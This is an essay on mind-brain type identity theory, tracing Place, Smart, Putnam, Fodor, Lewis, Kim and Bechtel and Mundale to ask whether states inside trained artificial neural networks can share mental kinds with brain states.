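# How type identity theorists can classify artificial network states that match brain functions

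## Mind-brain identity, Putnam's objection and the problem of a matching network state (1956–1974)

Type identity theory holds that each kind of mental state is identical with a kind of brain state, as water is identical with H2O. On this view, pain is a pattern of activity in the nervous system, not something that merely accompanies it. Philosophers in Oxford and Adelaide gave the view its modern form in the 1950s. By the mid-1970s most philosophers had dropped it, largely because of the objection that creatures with very different brains, and perhaps machines with no brain at all, seem able to share a mental state.

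The machines in that objection were imaginary, but artificial neural networks are real. These are computer systems that learn a task by adjusting many numerical settings, and some of their internal states do roughly what certain brain states do. An identity theorist therefore has to decide whether such a state belongs to the same mental kind as its counterpart in the brain. A kind, in this sense, is a class whose members have enough in common that what people learn from some of them holds for the rest. Gold is a kind, unlike the set of things somebody bought on a Tuesday.

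### Identity as a scientific hypothesis

In *Is Consciousness a Brain Process?* (1956), U. T. Place argued that logic alone cannot rule out the identity of consciousness with a brain process. He distinguished two uses of the word "is". It gives a definition in "a square is an equilateral rectangle", but in "his table is an old packing case" it tells us what the thing consists of, which we can learn only by looking. Critics who objected that "pain" does not mean "brain process" had confused the two uses. "Lightning" does not mean "motion of electric charges" either, yet lightning is a motion of electric charges. Water is now the stock example, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains that it is such a clear one because all water is H2O and all H2O is water.

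Place proposed that two sets of observations are observations of one event when the scientific observations, together with the relevant theory, directly explain the everyday ones. Lightning meets this test because charges moving through the air produce the stimulation that makes people report a flash. Correlation alone does not establish an identity: the tides correlate with the phases of the moon, but tide tables are not records of the moon, because the moon affects a tide gauge only by moving the water. For consciousness, the brain process would have to explain what people report when they describe their experiences.

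J. J. C. Smart, at Adelaide, made the identity claim more precise. In *Sensations and Brain Processes* (1959), he meant identity in the strict sense in which 7 is the smallest prime greater than 5. Sensations seemed to him the one thing left outside the physical picture, and he could not believe that basic laws of nature tie a simple sensation to a configuration of billions of neurons. He conceded that no experiment could decide between his view and epiphenomenalism, which holds that sensations are non-physical by-products of the brain, and he preferred his own view because it was simpler.

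Smart also needed to explain how people who know nothing about neurons can report their own brain processes. He answered that such reports are "topic-neutral". Someone who reports an orange after-image is saying, roughly, that something is going on in him like what goes on when he really sees an orange. The speaker leaves open what that something is, and whether it happens in a solid, in a gas or in no spatial medium at all. Smart wanted reports to leave this open so that what they describe could be a brain process, but his analysis equally allows it to be a process in silicon.

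The original thesis was narrower than the one its critics attacked. Place applied it to sensations and mental images, but thought it was basically right to analyse knowing, believing and understanding as dispositions to behave. The Australian philosopher D. M. Armstrong extended the identity to beliefs and desires in 1968, and Smart came to agree, as he recounts in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Mind/Brain Identity Theory*. Place continued to reject the extension, and compared a belief to the horsepower of a car. His version of the theory therefore doesn't cover the question of whether an AI system believes or understands something.

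### Types and tokens

The string "1 1 2" contains three numerals of two types, because the two 1s are tokens of the same type. Mental states can also be counted by type or by token. If two people have toothache, there are two tokens of one type of state.

Token identity is the claim that each particular mental event is a physical event. Type identity adds that all mental events of one kind are physical events of one kind. Block and Fodor (1972) noted in *What Psychological States are Not* that the type claim entails the token claim, but not vice versa. The wording of the 1950s papers does not always show which claim is meant. "Consciousness is a process in the brain" could be about individual episodes, while Smart's talk of a brain process "of sort X" sounds like a claim about types. Critics took the theory to be about types, and only that version is relevant to networks. If every event inside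 a computer is physical, then any mental event there is physical too, but this does not settle whether it is the same kind of mental event as one in a brain.

### One pain, many nervous systems

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam published the decisive objection in 1967 as "Psychological Predicates", later retitled "The Nature of Mental States". He agreed with the identity theorists that pain could be a brain state even though the two concepts differ, just as temperature is mean molecular kinetic energy. But he thought it very unlikely that pain was one.

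1. If pain is a kind of brain state, there is some physical-chemical state that a creature's brain is in whenever the creature is in pain, and only then.
2. Mammals, reptiles and octopuses all feel pain. Their brains must all be capable of that state, and no physically possible creature that cannot feel pain may be capable of it. The laws of nature must also guarantee the state in any extraterrestrial that feels pain.
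3. It is improbable that one physical-chemical state meets all these demands.
4. The theory is about every psychological state, so one failure is enough. If hunger in a mammal and hunger in an octopus have different physical-chemical correlates, the theory has collapsed.

The argument depends mainly on the third step, but Putnam gave no neuroanatomical evidence for it. He even mentioned a counterexample, that the eyes of octopuses and mammals evolved separately but have nearly the same structure. Brains everywhere might similarly converge on one state for pain. Putnam rightly called this hypothesis ambitious, but the octopus eye shows that it isn't absurd. The fourth step works only against someone who extends the theory to all of psychology, which Place did not do.

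Putnam's objection also assumes that "brain state" means a physical-chemical state. He read the term this way because identity theorists never mentioned any other kind. If they did mean another kind, he wrote, their hypothesis was empty until they specified it. This left room for a version of the theory that specifies another kind of state.

Putnam proposed replacing the brain-state theory with what philosophers now call functionalism, the view that a mental kind is defined by its causes and effects, whatever physical state has them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives a deliberately simple example in which pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause, and that tends to produce the belief that something is wrong with the body, the desire for the pain to stop, and wincing or moaning. If a certain kind of nerve-fiber activity plays this role in humans,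 humans are in pain when they have that activity. A Martian with some other state in the same role is in pain too.

Putnam based his own version on the probabilistic automaton, an abstract machine from the theory of computation. The machine is defined by a table that lists, for each internal state and each set of sensory inputs, the probability of each next state and each output. The table does not specify what the states are made of. Putnam suggested that being in pain consists in receiving certain inputs, normally signals of damage, to which the system as a whole assigns a strongly negative value. He added a condition to prevent a swarm of bees from counting as a single subject that feels pain.

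Putnam's positive argument starts from how people ascribe mental states. They judge that an animal is thirsty from its behavior. Similar behavior is some reason to suspect a similar internal organization, and a much weaker reason to suspect similar chemistry. But Putnam did not think that being in a mental state was only a matter of behavior. Two animals with all their motor nerves cut would behave the same way, because neither could do anything, but if one had also lost its pain fibers, only the other would feel pain.

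### Actual cases and possible ones

Realization is the relation in which a physical state plays the role that defines a higher-level state. Multiple realization occurs when one higher-level kind is realized in relevantly different physical kinds. Multiple realizability is only the possibility of this. For example, memory depends on the hippocampus in humans and on structures called mushroom bodies in bees. If these structures are relevantly different and both support the same kind of memory, that kind is multiply realized. A silicon implant that might one day store someone's memories shows at most that memory is multiply realizable.

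Whether an objector needs an actual second realizer or only a possible one depends on how strong an identity the theorist asserts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*, metaphysicians who came to hold that true identities are necessary needed only a possible second realizer, while philosophers closer to the brain sciences looked for actual ones.

Putnam's 1967 examples were animals and extraterrestrials, and Block and Fodor added machines. They gave three empirical grounds against type identity. First, the brain can move a function such as language to a new site after early injury. Second, evolution likely reached similar psychologies by different physiological routes. Third, they thought that for any match between psychology and physiology in an organism, engineers could probably build a machine with a similar psychology and a different physiology.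 The third ground holds only if psychological terms can apply to artifacts, which a skeptic about AI minds will not grant. A network that exists today strengthens their argument in one respect, because nobody has to imagine it, but its existence does not show that psychological terms apply to artifacts.

### Fodor's extension to the other sciences

In *Special Sciences*, Jerry Fodor (1974) turned the objection into a general account of why there are many sciences, arguing against the doctrine that every science reduces to physics. He wrote a law of a special science (any science other than basic physics) as "S1 situations bring about S2 situations". Reducing this law requires a physical law, "P1 situations bring about P2 situations", and two bridge laws, one matching S1 with P1 and one matching S2 with P2. A science reduces to physics if all its laws can be reduced this way, which requires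 each of its kinds to correspond, as a matter of law, to a kind in physics.

Fodor thought this very unlikely, and his best example comes from economics. Gresham's law, that bad money drives out good, is about monetary exchanges. Some of these involve strings of wampum, some dollar bills, and some a signature on a check. Every exchange is a physical event, as token physicalism requires. But a physical description covering all of them would be a long list joined by "or", and the list would have to include every possible form of money.

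A reductionist could still accept the list and call it a physical kind. Fodor replied that such lists do not behave like kinds. It is a law that sunlight on green plants causes carbohydrate synthesis, and a law that friction causes heat. It does not follow that there is a law by which either sunlight on green plants or friction causes either carbohydrate synthesis or heat. Findings about the plants would not apply to friction. Fodor also considered the opposite approach, in which economists recognize a separate kind of monetary system for each physical form of money. Their laws might then have no exceptions, but none would cover money in general.

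Fodor argued that psychology stands to neurology much as economics stands to physics. In 1974, he wrote that firm data supported only the coarsest correspondences between psychological and neurological types. He expected computers to weaken the case for reductionism further, because an automaton might satisfy psychological descriptions but no neurological ones. He wrote that the old ideal of a unified science was "at the mercy of progress in the field of computer simulation." This argument, too, depends on the automaton having a psychology, which Fodor presented as increasingly likely without giving an example.

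Putnam's objection still convinced people. Polger and Shapiro, in *The Puzzling Resilience of Multiple Realization* (2023), think the identity theory had almost no supporters by the early to mid-1970s. They suspect that much of the objection's appeal comes from the idea that minds compute and that any computation can run on any hardware.

### What a network state is

An artificial neural network is a great deal of simple arithmetic in a fixed arrangement. Its basic element, a unit, takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and applies a fixed rule to the sum. A common rule replaces negative sums with zero, so that for inputs x1, x2 and so on, weights w1, w2 and so on, and a constant b, the unit's activation is

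a = max(0, w1x1 + w2x2 + … + b).

Units come in layers, and each layer passes its activations to the next. In a network that classifies images, the first layer receives the picture's color values, about 150,000 numbers for a small photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. The last layer gives a score for each label, such as "cat" or "teapot". Engineers start with random weights, show the network labeled pictures, and let a training procedure adjust every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

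After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations change with every picture. A network state is a pattern in those activations, or a direction or feature within it. A direction is a weighted combination of many units' activity. Such a combination may have a high value whenever the picture contains a cat, even if no single unit does.

Physically, the numbers in this mathematical description are electrical charges in a chip's transistors, while brain activity consists of ions crossing cell membranes and chemicals crossing the gaps between cells.

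### Three ways to match

Suppose a person and an image network get the same photograph of a cat. The person says "cat", and the network gives "cat" its highest score. Let B be the state of the person's visual system by which she recognizes the cat, and let N be the pattern in one of the network's later layers that raises the "cat" score. Someone who says that N matches B may mean any of three things.

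People who say that a network matches a brain may mean that the two systems give the same outputs for the same inputs. For example, a person and a network might attach the same labels to a thousand photographs. Such a match concerns only external behavior. Putnam's example of two animals with severed nerves shows how little it can tell us about what happens inside the systems, and a long enough list of photographs with their labels would pass the same test.

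They may mean that activity in the network predicts activity in the brain. Researchers show the same pictures to both, record from neurons or scan the brain, and fit a formula that converts network activations into the recorded responses. Then they test the formula on pictures they didn't use to fit it. A good score shows that the two sets of activity carry related information about the pictures. But this is still a correlation, and Place's example of the moon and tides shows that correlation doesn't establish identity. The network and the brain can vary together because both depend on what is in the pictures. The score also depends partly on the formula, which can select and reweight whichever units improve the prediction.

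Or they may mean that N has the same causal role in the network that B has in the person. To show this, researchers have to suppress N and see whether the cat score drops, or produce N artificially and see whether the network classifies an image without a cat as a cat, and then compare the results with what happens when B is disturbed. Of the three senses, this is the one a functionalist cares about. It is also the hardest to pin down, because somebody has to decide how much of the role counts. B leads the person to expect purring or remember a childhood pet, while N leads only to a score. The match may be close if the role is only the step from visual features to a category, but an image classifier falls far short if the role includes everything recognition does in a human life.

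### Three claims that cannot all be true

For an identity theorist the trouble with the cat comes down to three claims, each of which has something going for it.

1. B and N belong to one mental kind.
2. B and N belong to different physical kinds.
3. A mental kind is one physical kind wherever it occurs.

By (3), the mental kind in question is a single physical kind, and by (1), B and N are both instances of it. So they share a physical kind, which contradicts (2). For the contradiction to hold, (2) has to mean that no physical kind of the sort relevant to psychology includes both B and N, because things can differ in kind at one level and share a kind at another. A cat and a dog, for example, are different species but both mammals.

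Functionalists reject (3) outright. They take the cat example to show what Putnam meant his octopus example to show, that physically different states can be the same kind of mental state, provided that N really has the role that makes a state a case of recognition.

Two other answers deny (1). Behavior restriction is the claim that the person and the network share a task or a performance but no psychological state. Kind splitting replaces the supposed single mental kind with a separate kind for each type of realizer, so that "recognizing a cat" names one thing in brains and another in networks.

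One can also deny (2). Declaring "B-or-N" a physical kind is too easy, and Fodor's example of sunlight and friction is the standard objection to it. A more serious approach is to find a coarse-grained functional kind that might include both brains and networks. This would be a physical kind described by organization and activity, without the material detail. Someone who takes this approach can agree with the functionalist that B and N should be classified together and still insist that what they share is physical.

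Finally, an identity theorist can keep (3) but limit its scope through local reduction, which identifies a mental kind with a physical kind only within one type of system. Recognizing a cat is then one physical state in human beings and may be a different one in image networks, just as the winning lottery number can be 3 one week and 61 the next.

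## Identity within one type of system (1969–1992)

The American philosopher David Lewis replied to Putnam in a 1969 review of the book that contained Putnam's paper. The lottery comparison comes from that review. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells it, the claims that only one number wins, that 03 wins and that 61 wins seem contradictory until someone adds that one number wins per week. Lewis thought the dispute about pain lacked a similar qualification. He held that pain is one physical state *per type of nervous system*, so Putnam's octopus example refutes only identity theories that omit this qualification. In humans, pain may be the firing of C-fibers, which philosophers use as a stand-in for whatever neuroscientists eventually find, and in mollusks it may be something else.

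### What the word "pain" picks out

Almost any theory can survive if its defenders add a qualification whenever a counterexample turns up. Lewis had a reason for adding this one. "The winning number" is not the name of a particular number but a description that different numbers satisfy in different weeks, and he thought that words for mental states work in the same way. Lewis (1994), in *Reduction of Mind*, gave the argument in general form:

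- Mental state M = the state that occupies the M-role.
- Physical state P = the state that occupies the M-role.
- Therefore M = P.

The M-role is the set of typical causes and effects that everyday psychology attaches to M. The first premise comes from reflecting on what the word for M means, and scientists have to discover the second. Smart had recommended the identity theory because it was simpler than a theory of two correlated things. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and Multiple Realizability* points out that Lewis's argument does not rely on simplicity, because the identity follows from the two premises.

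The argument works only if "pain" can refer to different states in different circumstances. Saul Kripke denied this, holding that "pain" is a rigid designator, a term that picks out the same thing in every possible situation. Lewis asked his readers to recall being in severe pain, and then to imagine a situation as similar as possible in which some other state played the same role in them. If "pain" were rigid, they would be in pain in only one of the two situations, but Lewis thought they couldn't tell the two apart, at least without laborious investigation. He admitted that this wouldn't force an opponent to agree.

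If "pain" is rigid and names a state of the human nervous system, a network without that state has no pain, whatever else goes on inside it. If Lewis is right, the word can refer to different states in different possible situations, and he saw no reason why it couldn't also do so for different creatures in the actual world. He named artificial intelligences as a possible case, and allowed that a pattern of currents on a silicon chip could, in principle, occupy a mental role.

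### Mad pain and Martian pain

Lewis's "Mad Pain and Martian Pain" (1980) imagines two people who are hard to fit into one theory. The madman has the physical state that is pain in the rest of us, but its causes and effects are different in him. Injury doesn't bring it on, and he doesn't wince or try to make it stop. The Martian winces and complains just as we do, but the inflation of cavities in his feet plays the role of pain in him. Lewis wanted to count both as being in pain. Functionalism excludes the madman because his state lacks the role, and an identity theory without the qualification excludes the Martian because his state is the wrong physical kind.

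According to Alward's *Mad, Martian, but not Mad Martian Pain* (2004), Lewis's solution is to apply the role to populations and the physical state to individuals. A state is pain for a population if it almost always has the causes and effects of pain when members of that population are in it. An individual is in pain if he is in the state that is pain for the appropriate population. So the madman is in pain because he is in the state that is pain for human beings.

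But which population is the appropriate one? Lewis offered four criteria. It counts in favor of a population

- that it is ours, since "pain" is our word,
- that the individual belongs to it,
- that the individual is not exceptional in it, and
- that it is a natural kind, such as a species.

These criteria can conflict, and Lewis gave no formula for weighing them. Alward tried counting how many each population meets. For a *mad Martian*, whose feet inflate without the usual causes and effects, three populations tie with two criteria each. Martians are a natural kind and include him, mad Martians include him and he is typical of them, and human beings are "us" and a natural kind.

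Unequal weights would break the tie, but Alward argued that no weighting works. Being human has to matter more than being typical if the human madman is to be classed with humans, and not with some wider biological genus in which his condition is normal. But being typical has to matter more than being human if a robot is to be classed with robots of its own design, which are not a natural kind. Alward concluded that Lewis's view might be unsalvageable.

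That conclusion is too quick, because it assumes that belonging to a population and the population's being a natural kind count equally. Suppose a population earns 2 points for being human, 4 if the individual belongs to it, 1 if he is typical of it and 2 for being a natural kind. The population Lewis needs then wins every time:

| Individual | Population Lewis needs | Rival populations |
|---|---|---|
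| Ordinary Martian | Martians, 7 | Humans, 4 |
| Human madman | Humans, 8 | Wider genus, 7; mad humans, 5 |
| Mad Martian | Martians, 6 | Mad Martians, 5; humans, 4 |
| Robot | Robots of its design, 5 | Humans, 4 |

The points are arbitrary, and a critic may fairly ask why anyone's pain should depend on them. They also leave one case unsolved. A faulty robot belongs both to the group of robots with its design and to the group with its fault, but it is typical only of the faulty group. The faulty group therefore scores higher under any weighting that gives typicality some value, unless the design counts as a natural kind. Human beings can have mad pain because they belong to a species, so whether an artificial system can have it depends on whether its design is enough like a species.

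### Kim's restricted laws

Lewis was arguing about what mental words refer to. Jaegwon Kim, then at Brown University, was more interested in what a science of the mind would look like if the physical states varied. Polger and Shapiro list both men among the early skeptics about Putnam's argument, Kim since 1972. He gave the fullest version of his view twenty years later. As Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, read it, Putnam's argument was an attack on laws of the form M ↔ P, in which one physical state accompanies a mental state in everything that has a mind. Kim replaced them with laws of the form

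S → (M ↔ P).

S stands for having a certain physical structure, M for being in a certain mental state, and P for being in a certain physical state. The single arrow means "if … then" and the double arrow means "if and only if". So any system with structure S is in M exactly when it is in P. To be a law, this must hold because of how nature works, not by coincidence. Systems with a different structure fall under a different law, which links the same M to a different P.

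Some philosophers had tried to accommodate multiple realization more simply, by dropping "only if" and requiring just that physical state P be sufficient for mental state M. Kim replied that this isn't enough for somebody designing a machine with a certain psychology. For each mental state, she has to build in a physical state that brings it about and make sure the mental state is absent when it should be. She can't do both if she knows only one sufficient condition. She needs a physical state that is both necessary and sufficient within her machine. Kim thought this was especially clear for computers.

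Given such laws, psychologists' findings follow from physical ones. Kim's example of a possible psychological law is that sharp pains at random intervals cause anxiety. In this example, S is the structure of the human nervous system.

1. S → (pain ↔ P1).
2. S → (anxiety ↔ P2).
3. In systems with structure S, random bursts of P1 cause P2.
4. So in systems with structure S, random sharp pains cause anxiety.

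Neuroscientists would have to establish the third line. The conclusion is the psychological law restricted to humans. Kim called a psychology "locally reduced" when all its laws, restricted in this way, follow from a physical theory. If the law also holds for Martians, it needs a second derivation from Martian physiology. Kim suspected that Fodor already accepted all this but called it local explanation instead of reduction.

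A double arrow expresses only a correlation, though, which is weaker than an identity. Kim held that a reduction with real significance for what exists must also identify the mental property with the physical one. In the example, human pain would be identical to P1.

### Temperature

Defenders of local reduction often cite temperature as an example from physics. In a gas, temperature is the average kinetic energy of the molecules. In Kim's notation, S is "is a gas", M is having a certain temperature, and P is having a certain average molecular energy. In a solid, a lattice holds the molecules in place so that they can only vibrate, and temperature is the average of their maximum kinetic energy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia. In a plasma, the molecules have broken apart, so temperature is different again. A vacuum contains no molecules but can still have a temperature, that of the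 radiation in it. Patricia Churchland, Clifford Hooker and Berent Enç all used cases like this in the 1980s. If a textbook example of reduction survives this much variation, variation alone cannot rule out a reduction of pain.

The temperature example is less helpful for deciding whether a reduction should stop at local identities, because physicists also have a definition of temperature that covers gases, solids and radiation. They define it as the energy a system gains per unit of added entropy, where entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements are available to the system. This general quantity explains why heat flows from a hot solid to a cool gas. Nobody has found a comparable quantity for pain, but local reductionists think the identity theory doesn't need one.

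Ronald Endicott asked in 1993 what the strategy of indexing mental kinds to a species reduces. It helps to reduce the psychologies of particular species, but it may replace general psychology, whose kinds cut across species, rather than reduce it. With temperature, by contrast, physicists kept the general theory as well.

### Choosing a structure for networks

Applying Kim's law to the network state N from the cat example requires specifying S. "Artificial neural network" is far too broad. The architecture, meaning the arrangement of units and layers that engineers set before training, is a natural choice, but two networks with the same architecture start from different random weights and still have different weights after training.

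Even a difference in the order of units causes a problem for type identity. Exchanging two units in the same layer of a trained network, say units 12 and 40, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the network's scores for every picture exactly the same. But activity that used to occur in unit 12 now occurs in unit 40. Nothing in training favors one order over the other. So "the network recognizes a cat if and only if unit 12 is active" could be true of the original network and false of the rearranged one.

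Lewis warned against counting differences like this as real variation. He imagined two calculators of identical design, each with a switch that selects which of two registers stores the amount carried in an addition. Even if the switches are set differently, the carrying role in both machines belongs to a state of the selected register, so it would be a mistake to say that different states play that role. Similarly, the twin networks share a state if we describe it by its place in the wiring instead of by a unit number.

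Networks from separate training runs can differ by more than the order of their units. To recognize a cat, one might rely mainly on ear shape and another on fur texture. A description loose enough to cover both, such as "whatever raises the cat score", identifies the state by its role but doesn't specify which physical state plays that role, as P was supposed to do.

A single trained set of weights is a safer choice for S. P can then be a direction in the activity of one layer, and the law holds for every copy. A direction that picks out cats at the end of training may pick out nothing in particular near the start, so S could be narrowed further to a checkpoint, a version of the weights that engineers save during training. Kim's formulation permits this, since he allowed one individual to belong to different structure types at different times.

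Suppose, then, that human brains are similar enough to count as one type, and that engineers train three networks, A, B and C, with the same architecture but different random starting weights. Suppose also that all three really do recognize cats, and that engineers save 100 checkpoints from each run at which this is so. The number of identities needed for this one mental kind depends on the choice of S:

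| What counts as one structure | Identities for networks | Total, including the human one |
|---|---|---|
| The architecture | 1 | 2 |
| The trained set of weights | 3 | 4 |
| The checkpoint | 300 | 301 |

A type identity theorist can use the top row only if the three networks share a state that can be described without referring to its role. For a psychology with 50 mental kinds, the totals become 100, 200 and 15,050. The totals grow again if S also includes the type of chip.

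The identities on a long list could all be true, but the list is less useful if each training run needs its own identity. Researchers who find the state by which A recognizes cats then can't assume that B has it, and they have to start over with every new run. But an identity that holds for A's weights also holds for a million copies of A, which are much more alike in the relevant respects than any two human brains.

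### A population of copies

Lewis's theory requires a population rather than a structure. For a widely used model, which may have millions of copies running at once, the obvious population is those copies. Each copy is normally typical of that population. Since all the copies carry out the same calculations, a state that plays the role of recognition in one will play it in nearly all.

It is harder to say whether the copies form a natural kind. They have no common ancestry in the biological sense, and people made them for a purpose. But what an engineer learns from one copy holds for the rest, which is usually the point of calling something a kind. The population could also be all networks with that architecture, or all image classifiers. Lewis's criteria favor the copies over these larger groups only if a copy would be exceptional in the larger group or the larger group is less of a natural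 kind.

The choice affects how a damaged copy is classified. Suppose that in one copy of A, damage to the connections after state N makes N raise the score for "teapot". If the copies of A count as a natural kind, this copy is like the madman, because N is still the state that is cat recognition for its population. When it is in N, it recognizes a cat even though it answers "teapot". If the copies don't count as a natural kind, the damaged copy belongs with others damaged in the same way, and it doesn't recognize a cat.

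If the engineers then deleted all the undamaged copies, the damaged copy might stop recognizing cats although nothing had happened inside it. The title of *David Lewis, Anesthesia by Genocide* (2011) alludes to a similar awkward result, that killing other members of a population might change whether one individual is in pain. A defender could include past copies in the population, but would then have to say how far back the population goes and whether it includes earlier checkpoints.

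Lewis extended the approach beyond pain to what a person believes, desires and means. His *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983) corrected his earlier account of how the physical facts about a person, Karl, settle these. He had treated Karl in isolation, which would be right only if Karl were a unique being. A network that exists in a single copy is closer to a unique being than any person is, so the facts about that network alone might have to be enough. But it would be strange if copying the network changed the method for finding out what it believes.

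### Variation inside one brain

Critics of local reduction rejected the assumption, used so far, that the human brain counts as a single structure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Ned Block argued in 1978 that psychologists who narrowed their kinds until each matched one neural kind would lose most of their generalizations. Endicott added evidence from neuroscience that different neural structures can support the same psychological function in one person at different times, because of injury, development or changes in task demands. Terence Horgan went further in 1993, writing that, for all anyone knew, a mental state might have many different neural realizers in one person at a single moment.

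Given these objections, S may have to narrow from the human species to one person, and then to one person this year, if the structure has to be the same wherever the law applies. The resulting laws could be exact but useless to a psychologist. Endicott required kinds to be narrow enough to escape multiple realization but broad enough to explain something, and he doubted that local reductionists could satisfy both demands.

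Kim had already considered this objection. He observed that neuroscientists look for mechanisms that most normal members of a species share, and that this search would make little sense if people's brains differed greatly in how they realized mental states. He also argued that great differences would not affect the metaphysics, because each person's psychology would still depend on, and reduce to, that person's own neurobiology. A general human psychology would then be impossible, but he thought its possibility was a fortunate fact about human beings, not something a philosopher could guarantee.

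The argument from neuroscience is good evidence against extreme variation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Kim and John Bickle both drew on the field's success in applying findings from one nervous system to others, including from macaques to people. Reorganization after brain damage also follows regular patterns, and the recovered function is usually worse than the original, so the new structure may not do quite the same thing. Kim's metaphysical reply is sound, but in making it he concedes Block and Endicott's main point, because a separate reduction for each person does not provide the general explanations they were defending.

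In 1998, Bickle gave his own answer by returning to the example of temperature. The molecules of a gas at one temperature can be arranged in indefinitely many ways, and the arrangement changes from moment to moment. For example, three molecules with energies of 1, 2 and 3 units have the same average energy as three with 2 units each. So temperature has many realizers within a single sample of gas, and scientists still accept its reduction. This meets Horgan's challenge directly if mental states have something comparable to average energy.

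Different activity patterns within one trained network may well share a single state. Suppose the cat score depends on the sum of the activity in two units. The patterns (3, 1) and (1, 3) both give 4, so they are two ways of being in the same state, and the direction that adds the two numbers corresponds to the average. A network whose weights stay fixed after training also lacks the plasticity that Endicott described in brains, so a stable S may be easier to find for a finished network than for a person. But the sum over A's units is not defined for B's units, so Bickle's answer doesn't reduce the number of training runs that need separate identities.

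### Whether the role does all the work

For Lewis, N belongs on the right-hand side of Kim's law, rather than some other state of the network, because N occupies the role of recognition in networks of that type. Kim allowed that the criteria for applying a word like "pain" may also be mostly functional. It then seems that functionalists decide which systems have the mental state, and identity theorists name the state that functionalists have already found.

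This worry is justified for whole types of system. Nothing about silicon or transistors shows that a network recognizes cats. Kim's law can't show it either, because it specifies only which physical state would accompany recognition in systems of a given structure. Someone who denies that networks recognize anything will accept such a law only for states that never occur in networks. The dispute with that person is about recognition's functional role, including how much of what recognition does in a human life belongs to that role. Kim argued in *The myth of non-reductive materialism* (1989) that functionalism is compatible with reduction species by species.

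On Lewis's theory, the physical state does matter for individuals. The madman's state lacks pain's usual causal role in him, but he is in pain because the same physical state has that role in others. Functionalists who consider only the causes and effects of the individual's own state must disagree. The closing page of "Mad Pain and Martian Pain", reprinted with a postscript in Lewis (1983), treats both causal role and physical realization as relevant to whether a state is pain, and therefore to how it feels.

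Lewis also disagreed with some functionalists about what the word "pain" names. They use it for the property that everyone in pain shares, which is being in whichever state plays the role of pain in one's own kind, and they call the state itself the realization of pain. Lewis accepted both properties but thought "pain" names the state, because pain makes people wince and the shared property doesn't. He compared this to meat fried in Footscray, a suburb of Melbourne, which cooks because it is fried and not because it has the property of being either fried in Footscray or boiled in Bundoora. By the same reasoning, N raises the cat score in A, and the broader property of having some state with N's role has no additional effect.

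Block also asked what the pains of dogs and people have in common that makes them all pains. Kim answered that they share a pattern of causes and effects and need not share anything intrinsic. A functionalist would have to give the same answer. Kim then compared pain to jade, which turned out to be two minerals, and doubted that pain in general was a scientific kind.

### What follows for attributions to networks

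On this approach, "the network recognizes a cat" can be literally true. So can "the network believes that it is raining", if some state of the network has the role of that belief. The word "belief" applies to people and networks by the same standard but refers to a different physical state in each type of system. Lewis insisted that such restricted identities are still identities between types. "Belief in A is state Q" covers every occurrence of Q in every copy of A.

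The restriction also limits what can be inferred about one type of system from another. Kim held that a law well confirmed in humans gives no reason to expect the same of Martians, because the human law depends on human wiring. The causes and effects that define belief are the only features guaranteed to carry over from humans to networks that have beliefs. So if psychologists find that people cling to beliefs they have defended in public, that is not yet evidence that such networks do the same.

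Beliefs raise a further difficulty that pain doesn't. Lewis doubted that each belief had to be a separate state. A map of Melbourne shows that Collingwood is east of Fitzroy, but no piece of the map carries only that information. If a mind represents the world the way a map does, then no single state is the belief about Collingwood, and only the whole system of beliefs can be identical with a physical state. Lewis thought connectionist networks, as people then called artificial neural networks, were even less like a list of sentences than a map is. A local identity for belief might therefore pair everything a network believes with one large state, leaving "the belief that it is raining" without a state of its own.

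## Describing brains and networks at the same grain (from 1999)

Lewis and Kim accepted that pain might be one physical state in people and another in octopuses, so they restricted each identity claim to one kind of creature. William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale, two philosophers of neuroscience, doubted that anyone had shown the states to differ in a way that mattered. In *Multiple Realizability Revisited* (1999), they argued that multiple realization follows from describing mental states more broadly than brain states, and that this mismatch explains the appeal of Putnam's argument. Philosophers count both a person and an octopus as hungry, but describe brain states in such detail that no two species, and perhaps no two people, could share one.

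The grain of a description is how much detail it uses to sort things into kinds. Hunger makes both people and octopuses look for food, but they look for different foods, in different ways and under different conditions. A psychologist who took these differences into account would say the two species have different kinds of hunger. A neuroscientist who ignored comparable differences between their brains might classify their brain states as the same kind.

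Suppose a person and a macaque monkey both look at a cat. There are four ways to combine a coarse or a fine description of the mind with a coarse or a fine description of the brain:

| Mental description | Brain description | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse: both recognize an animal | Coarse: both have activity in the visual pathway for objects | One mental kind, one brain kind |
| Coarse | Fine: each species has its own pattern of activity | One mental kind, two brain kinds |
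| Fine: only the person recognizes it as something called "cat" | Fine | Two mental kinds, two brain kinds |
| Fine | Coarse | Two mental kinds, one brain kind |

Only the second row looks like multiple realization. The last row comes from the opposite mismatch and is no better as evidence about minds and brains.

Functionalists can't avoid the problem by defining mental states through their causes and effects, because these can also be described coarsely or finely. For example, the effect of believing that it is about to rain can be described coarsely as avoiding getting wet, or more finely as looking for an umbrella. Two creatures may therefore have the same belief on the coarse description but different beliefs on the fine one.

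### How neuroscientists draw brain maps

The diagnosis depends largely on neuroscientists using coarser descriptions as well as fine ones. Bechtel and Mundale (1997) argued that they do, in a conference paper with the same main title. They considered the "brain state" of the philosophical debate, a complete physical-chemical condition of the brain, close to a philosopher's fiction. Neuroscientists talk about activity in a brain area or group of areas, and they have to decide where one area ends and the next begins.

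In 1909, the German anatomist Korbinian Brodmann published a map that divides the human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, into 47 areas. He drew the borders where the types of cells and the thickness of their layers changed. He studied 55 mammal species and gave the same number to areas that he thought corresponded across species. Although his criteria were anatomical, his ultimate goal was a theory of what the areas do.

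Daniel Felleman and David van Essen's 1991 map of the macaque's visual cortex has 32 areas. Researchers could identify only a minority of them by cell structure, which was Brodmann's criterion. About half have a layout that preserves the arrangement of the visual scene, and connections to other areas helped identify nearly all 32. Bechtel and Mundale pointed out that layout and connections both relate to function, since the layout preserves spatial relations and connections carry information. The researchers studied monkeys mainly to learn about human vision.

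Brain imaging seemed to support the same conclusion. Researchers fit each person's scan to a standard brain and average the results over many people. Bechtel and Mundale argued that very little would remain after averaging if individuals differed as much as defenders of multiple realization suggest.

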